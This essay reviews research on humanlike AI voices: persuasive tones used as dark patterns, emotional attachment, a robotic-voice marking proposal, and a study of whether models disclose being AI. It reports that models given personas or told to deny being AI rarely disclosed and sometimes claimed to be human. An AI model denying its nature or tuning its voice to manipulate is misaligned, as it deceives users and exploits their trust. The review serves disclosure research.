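Many designers answer that users will get used to the mismatch. Moore replies that this takes sustained exposure, and people who have a bad first encounter don't come back. That is a good point about products in 2016, but the mismatch has since become much smaller because current systems can hold open-ended conversations, and Moore's rule allows the voice to improve along with the other parts. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models passed the Turing test, where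 a judge has to work out which of two partners is the machine. This result makes it difficult to maintain Moore's suspicion that sustained conversation between people and machines might be impossible in principle.

The rule still makes sense for machines with limited abilities. If a parking meter sounds like a concierge, people will ask it about restaurants. Even a very capable assistant may sound sympathetic without being able to do what a sympathetic person would, such as ring back the next day or take responsibility for bad advice.

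### The voice as a salesperson

The more a voice influences people, the more it matters who controls it. *Dark patterns* are design features, such as a hard-to-find "unsubscribe" button, that push people into choices that benefit the designer. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tone of voice can work the same way. They gave female Mandarin voices from the Chinese company Xunfei an authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain tone, each at normal and exaggerated strength. Thirty-six people, 23 years old on average, used a website where the voices recommended products and answered factual questions. The researchers compared their choices with those made after hearing a neutral voice.

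| Task | Tone | Neutral | Normal | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the promoted product | Authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| Choosing the promoted false answer | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
| Intention to buy (1 to 7) | Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 | about 3.2 |
| Intention to buy (1 to 7) | Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74 | 3.24 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the change in the top row as an increase of more than 2,000%. That sounds more dramatic than it is, because the baseline is probably a single person. The percentages match 1, 12 and 21 people out of 34. A rise from 1 to 21 is still large, and the result for false answers is more worrying, since people were choosing what to believe.

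In the factual task, a friendly voice lowered trust in the information from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant said that overly friendly voices resembled sales pitches. So no single voice is persuasive for every task, and a company would have to tune the voice to the task, which is easy with current software.

The experiment has some weaknesses. If the competing options kept the neutral voice, as the design suggests, the promoted one may have won partly because it stood out. The tones also differed from their descriptions. The friendly voice was supposed to have a raised pitch, but at normal strength it averaged 225 Hz, below the neutral voice's 248 Hz. The participants were also young, and they made their choices on a test website without spending their own money.

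Zhang and colleagues varied the tone of the voice but not its humanlikeness, which is the most important limitation for designers. An audibly robotic voice can also speak slowly and firmly, so making machines sound like machines wouldn't necessarily stop this kind of manipulation, though it could remind people that somebody programmed the tone. Zhang and colleagues cite a suggestion from Dubiel and colleagues that the fidelity of a voice could itself be a dark pattern, but this is not a measured effect.

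Studies disagree on whether speech is more persuasive than text. *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, an experiment with 180 people, found that a recommendation was most persuasive as text on a screen, and that people worried most about security when a smart speaker delivered it. Giving the assistant a human name made it more persuasive and reduced people's worries about their autonomy. Gausen and colleagues report a more recent study by Voorveld and colleagues (2025), which found that synthetic speech that responded to what the user had said was more persuasive than the same content as text. The newer voices were presumably better, and responding to the user may matter as much as how the voice sounds.

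A voice can also influence listeners because it resembles them. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports an experiment in which people heard misinformation about COVID-19 from a voice assistant. Among those who had decided against vaccination, 38% changed their minds, many of them after hearing an assistant that they had customised or that had a personality like theirs. Many became more favourable to the vaccine, so the misinformation evidently didn't simply persuade them. The result is better evidence that such voices change how people process a message than that they make people believe it.

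Companies can exploit this without understanding it. The forum question *What should the norms around AI voices be* points out that a company could test slight variations of a voice on its users and keep whichever holds their attention longest. This would probably also select for persuasive voices. The question also mentions the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reply that it is acceptable for companies to offer voices as compelling as users want. That reply is convincing for a voice somebody picks for an audiobook, but weaker when a user wants a pleasant voice and unknowingly gets one that a company selected to increase sales.

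Cute voices raise the same concern. Zhang and colleagues cite Lacey and Caudwell's argument that cuteness in home robots can be a dark pattern, because it arouses feelings that help the robot's maker collect data. Pikachu's popularity suggests that a voice could arouse such feelings without sounding very human.

### Attachment

People may also grow too fond of a voice, or too dependent on it. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them Google researchers, accept that AI assistants could give practical help and, within limits, emotional support. They want these relationships to preserve people's autonomy and not to rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". They think fluent language, human-seeming qualities and the number of tasks people can hand over all make dependence more likely.

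It isn't yet clear how much a humanlike voice adds to this. Gausen and colleagues expect risk to rise suddenly with the move from text to speech, because listeners automatically take intonation, accent and emotion as signs of a person, even when they know the speaker is a machine. They cite Phang and colleagues (2025), who found more social and emotional cues in usage data from voice conversations. They also cite the same study and Fang and colleagues (2025) for effects of chatbots on trust, emotional well-being and attachment.

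Usage data can't show that the voice caused the emotional conversations, because people who want company may choose to speak instead of type. Comparing speech with text also doesn't show what would happen if the voice were less human. To test that, researchers could give people the same assistant for several weeks, with voices that differed only in humanlikeness, and then measure how lonely and how dependent on it they were. If people became just as attached to less human voices that were equally pleasant, making a voice sound robotic would not protect them.

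### Making AI sound like a robot

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025; first published in *IEEE Spectrum*), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that people need to know whether they are talking to a person or to "a robot with an agenda set by the person who controls it". They think written labels won't work because speech turns up in too many places, so the voice itself should signal that it is artificial. The signal would have to work in any language and in clips as short as a second, without limiting what the AI can say.

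Schneier and Raghavan's solution is a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks of the 1960s television series *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady low tone. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that companies agree on a standard tone between 30 and 80 Hz and an effect of at least 20%.

Suppose that the percentage, $d$, is the share of the modulated sound in the final mix, and that $x(t)$ is the original voice and $f$ the frequency of the tone:

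$$y(t) = (1-d)\,x(t) + d\,x(t)\sin(2\pi f t)$$

Multiplying two tones produces new tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. A speaker with an F0 of 200 Hz produces energy at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. A 30 Hz modulator adds tones at 170 and 230 Hz around the 200 Hz component, and at 370 and 430 Hz around the 400 Hz component. These tones aren't multiples of 200, so they don't fit the regular pattern of a human voice, and the result sounds metallic. At a 25% mix, each added tone has a sixth of the amplitude of the original component (0.125 / 0.75), and at 40% it has a third (0.2 / 0.6).

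Making synthetic voices sound robotic has advantages. The effect takes very little computing and works in real time, and decades of films and television have taught people to associate it with machines. It also lasts as long as the speech does, so somebody who misses the start of a call can still tell that the voice is synthetic.

Schneier and Raghavan say the effect leaves a voice intelligible, but several people who commented on the essay disagreed after listening to the samples. One with slightly impaired hearing found the strongest version almost too garbled to understand. Another said the low rumble hurt in headphones, and a third expected to get annoyed after listening for any length of time. Several thought the voice sounded like a bad connection rather than a robot, which is a serious problem because the effect is meant to help people recognize a robot. A few comments aren't an experiment,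 but they are consistent with the low ratings that listeners in Linz gave the metallic version of Vicki.

Schneier and Raghavan concede that scammers wouldn't add the effect, but they argue that criminals ignore every security standard and that most AI speech will come from large companies' services, which could adopt it. One commenter saw a worse problem, that marking legitimate synthetic voices would leave people more exposed to fraudulent ones.

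Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Out of 100 calls, let 60 come from people, 38 from companies' AI agents and 2 from scammers with cloned voices, all sounding human:

| | No robotic effect | Companies use the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that sound human | 100 | 62 |
| Machines among them | 40 (40%) | 2 (3%) |
| Scams among them | 2 (2%) | 2 (3%) |

Once the companies mark their voices, a human-sounding voice will almost always be a person's. Listeners will learn this and stop wondering whether a caller is a person, even though there will be as many cloned voices as before and they will make up a slightly larger share of human-sounding calls. Whether more people would fall for scams depends on how much their suspicion protects them now, which nobody seems to have measured. This objection also applies, more weakly, to spoken disclosure.

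The proposal to mark "all talking AIs" is also too broad. Some synthetic speech conveys a person's words, such as a translation of what a caller is saying or the voices used to protect storytellers in the civic-dialogue experiment. A robotic effect on those voices would wrongly suggest that the words didn't come from a person.

### Asking the voice what it is

Another approach is to let designers make a voice sound as human as they like, but have it answer honestly when asked whether it is an AI. The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act both require services to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. But Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, find that these laws give little guidance on how to disclose this reliably in a live conversation. A label on a website doesn't help someone on the phone, for example. Companies therefore have to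 decide for themselves when and how often a voice should say it is an AI.

Gausen and colleagues propose that an AI should always identify itself as an AI when somebody directly asks. It may still play a role, so it can say yes to "Are you my maths tutor?" but not to "Are you a human?", which asks what it is. They considered a universal password that would make any AI reveal itself, but rejected it because many people wouldn't know it and attackers would know what to disable.

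They then tested whether current systems do this. They wrote 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of background instructions, and ran every combination ten times, for 7,000 text trials per model. For speech, they had six synthetic voices ask the questions, for 42,000 trials per model. The instructions came in four types, from "You are a helpful assistant" to a persona ordered never to admit to being an AI. They tested six models in text and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, also in speech.

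When set up as plain assistants, most of the text models nearly always said that they were AI. When given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most of them said so less than 50% of the time. When ordered to deny being AI, every text model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. One answered that it was Marcus, "just a regular guy". The researchers also counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a low rate doesn't always mean that a model lied outright.

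GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often when people spoke to it than when they typed, while Hume's model sometimes disclosed more often in speech and sometimes less. Adding the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" made GPT-4o disclose more often in speech under every type of instruction but hardly changed Hume's spoken answers. Even with it, models told to deny being AI disclosed less than 25% of the time. A company that tests its chatbot in text can't assume that the spoken version will be as honest.

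The test used single questions in English, and its exact rates are probably out of date because GPT-4o is no longer a recent model. The more lasting problem is that companies that rent a voice model write the model's background instructions. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to build disclosure into the model during training, or into attached filters, where customers can't easily switch it off.

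Their rule protects only people who think to ask whether a voice is an AI. A parent who hears a child's cloned voice begging for ransom money won't think to ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope that public campaigns will make asking a habit. An announcement at the start of a call also informs people who don't ask, although a scammer can leave that out too.

### Between the extremes

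If a voice were pleasant but audibly artificial, people would know it was synthetic without a Dalek effect. One commenter on the robotic-voice essay suggested making voices less expressive, and Ross and colleagues' flatter voices were still fairly pleasant. But livelier pitch helped the agents in the customer-service experiment, so designers could instead keep the melody and timing human and change only the timbre. The processed voice in *Sound design for HRI* still suited its robot, which is encouraging.

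This approach has limits. In Cabral and colleagues' experiment, people liked the rebuilt voice far less than the original, even though it kept the actor's timing. Designers of such a voice would need to test, in the same experiment, whether nearly everyone recognises it as a machine within a second or two and whether people can stand listening to it for half an hour. No published experiment seems to have done this with current software.

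A humanlike voice still sounds better with a spoken disclosure, but it loses some of the appeal and response that come from passing as a person. In Luo and colleagues' sales calls, the loss was smaller when the disclosure came later, which gives sellers a reason to delay it. But a customer who learns at the end of a call that the agent was a machine has already been persuaded by it, so a late disclosure defeats the purpose. A short statement at the start and an honest answer whenever somebody asks would work better, and each can inform customers the other misses.

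Letting users choose makes sense because tastes differ so much that any single voice will disappoint many people. Someone who listens to a navigation app for two hours may want a flat, unobtrusive voice, while someone using a companion app may want the most human voice available. Offering a choice is risky, though, if people trust a voice more because they picked it, as the vaccine experiment tentatively suggests.

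Choice also works only for people who know they are using an AI. A customer who answers a call from a company can't choose the voice before the call starts. For those calls, the company should have the voice say in its first sentence that it is an AI.
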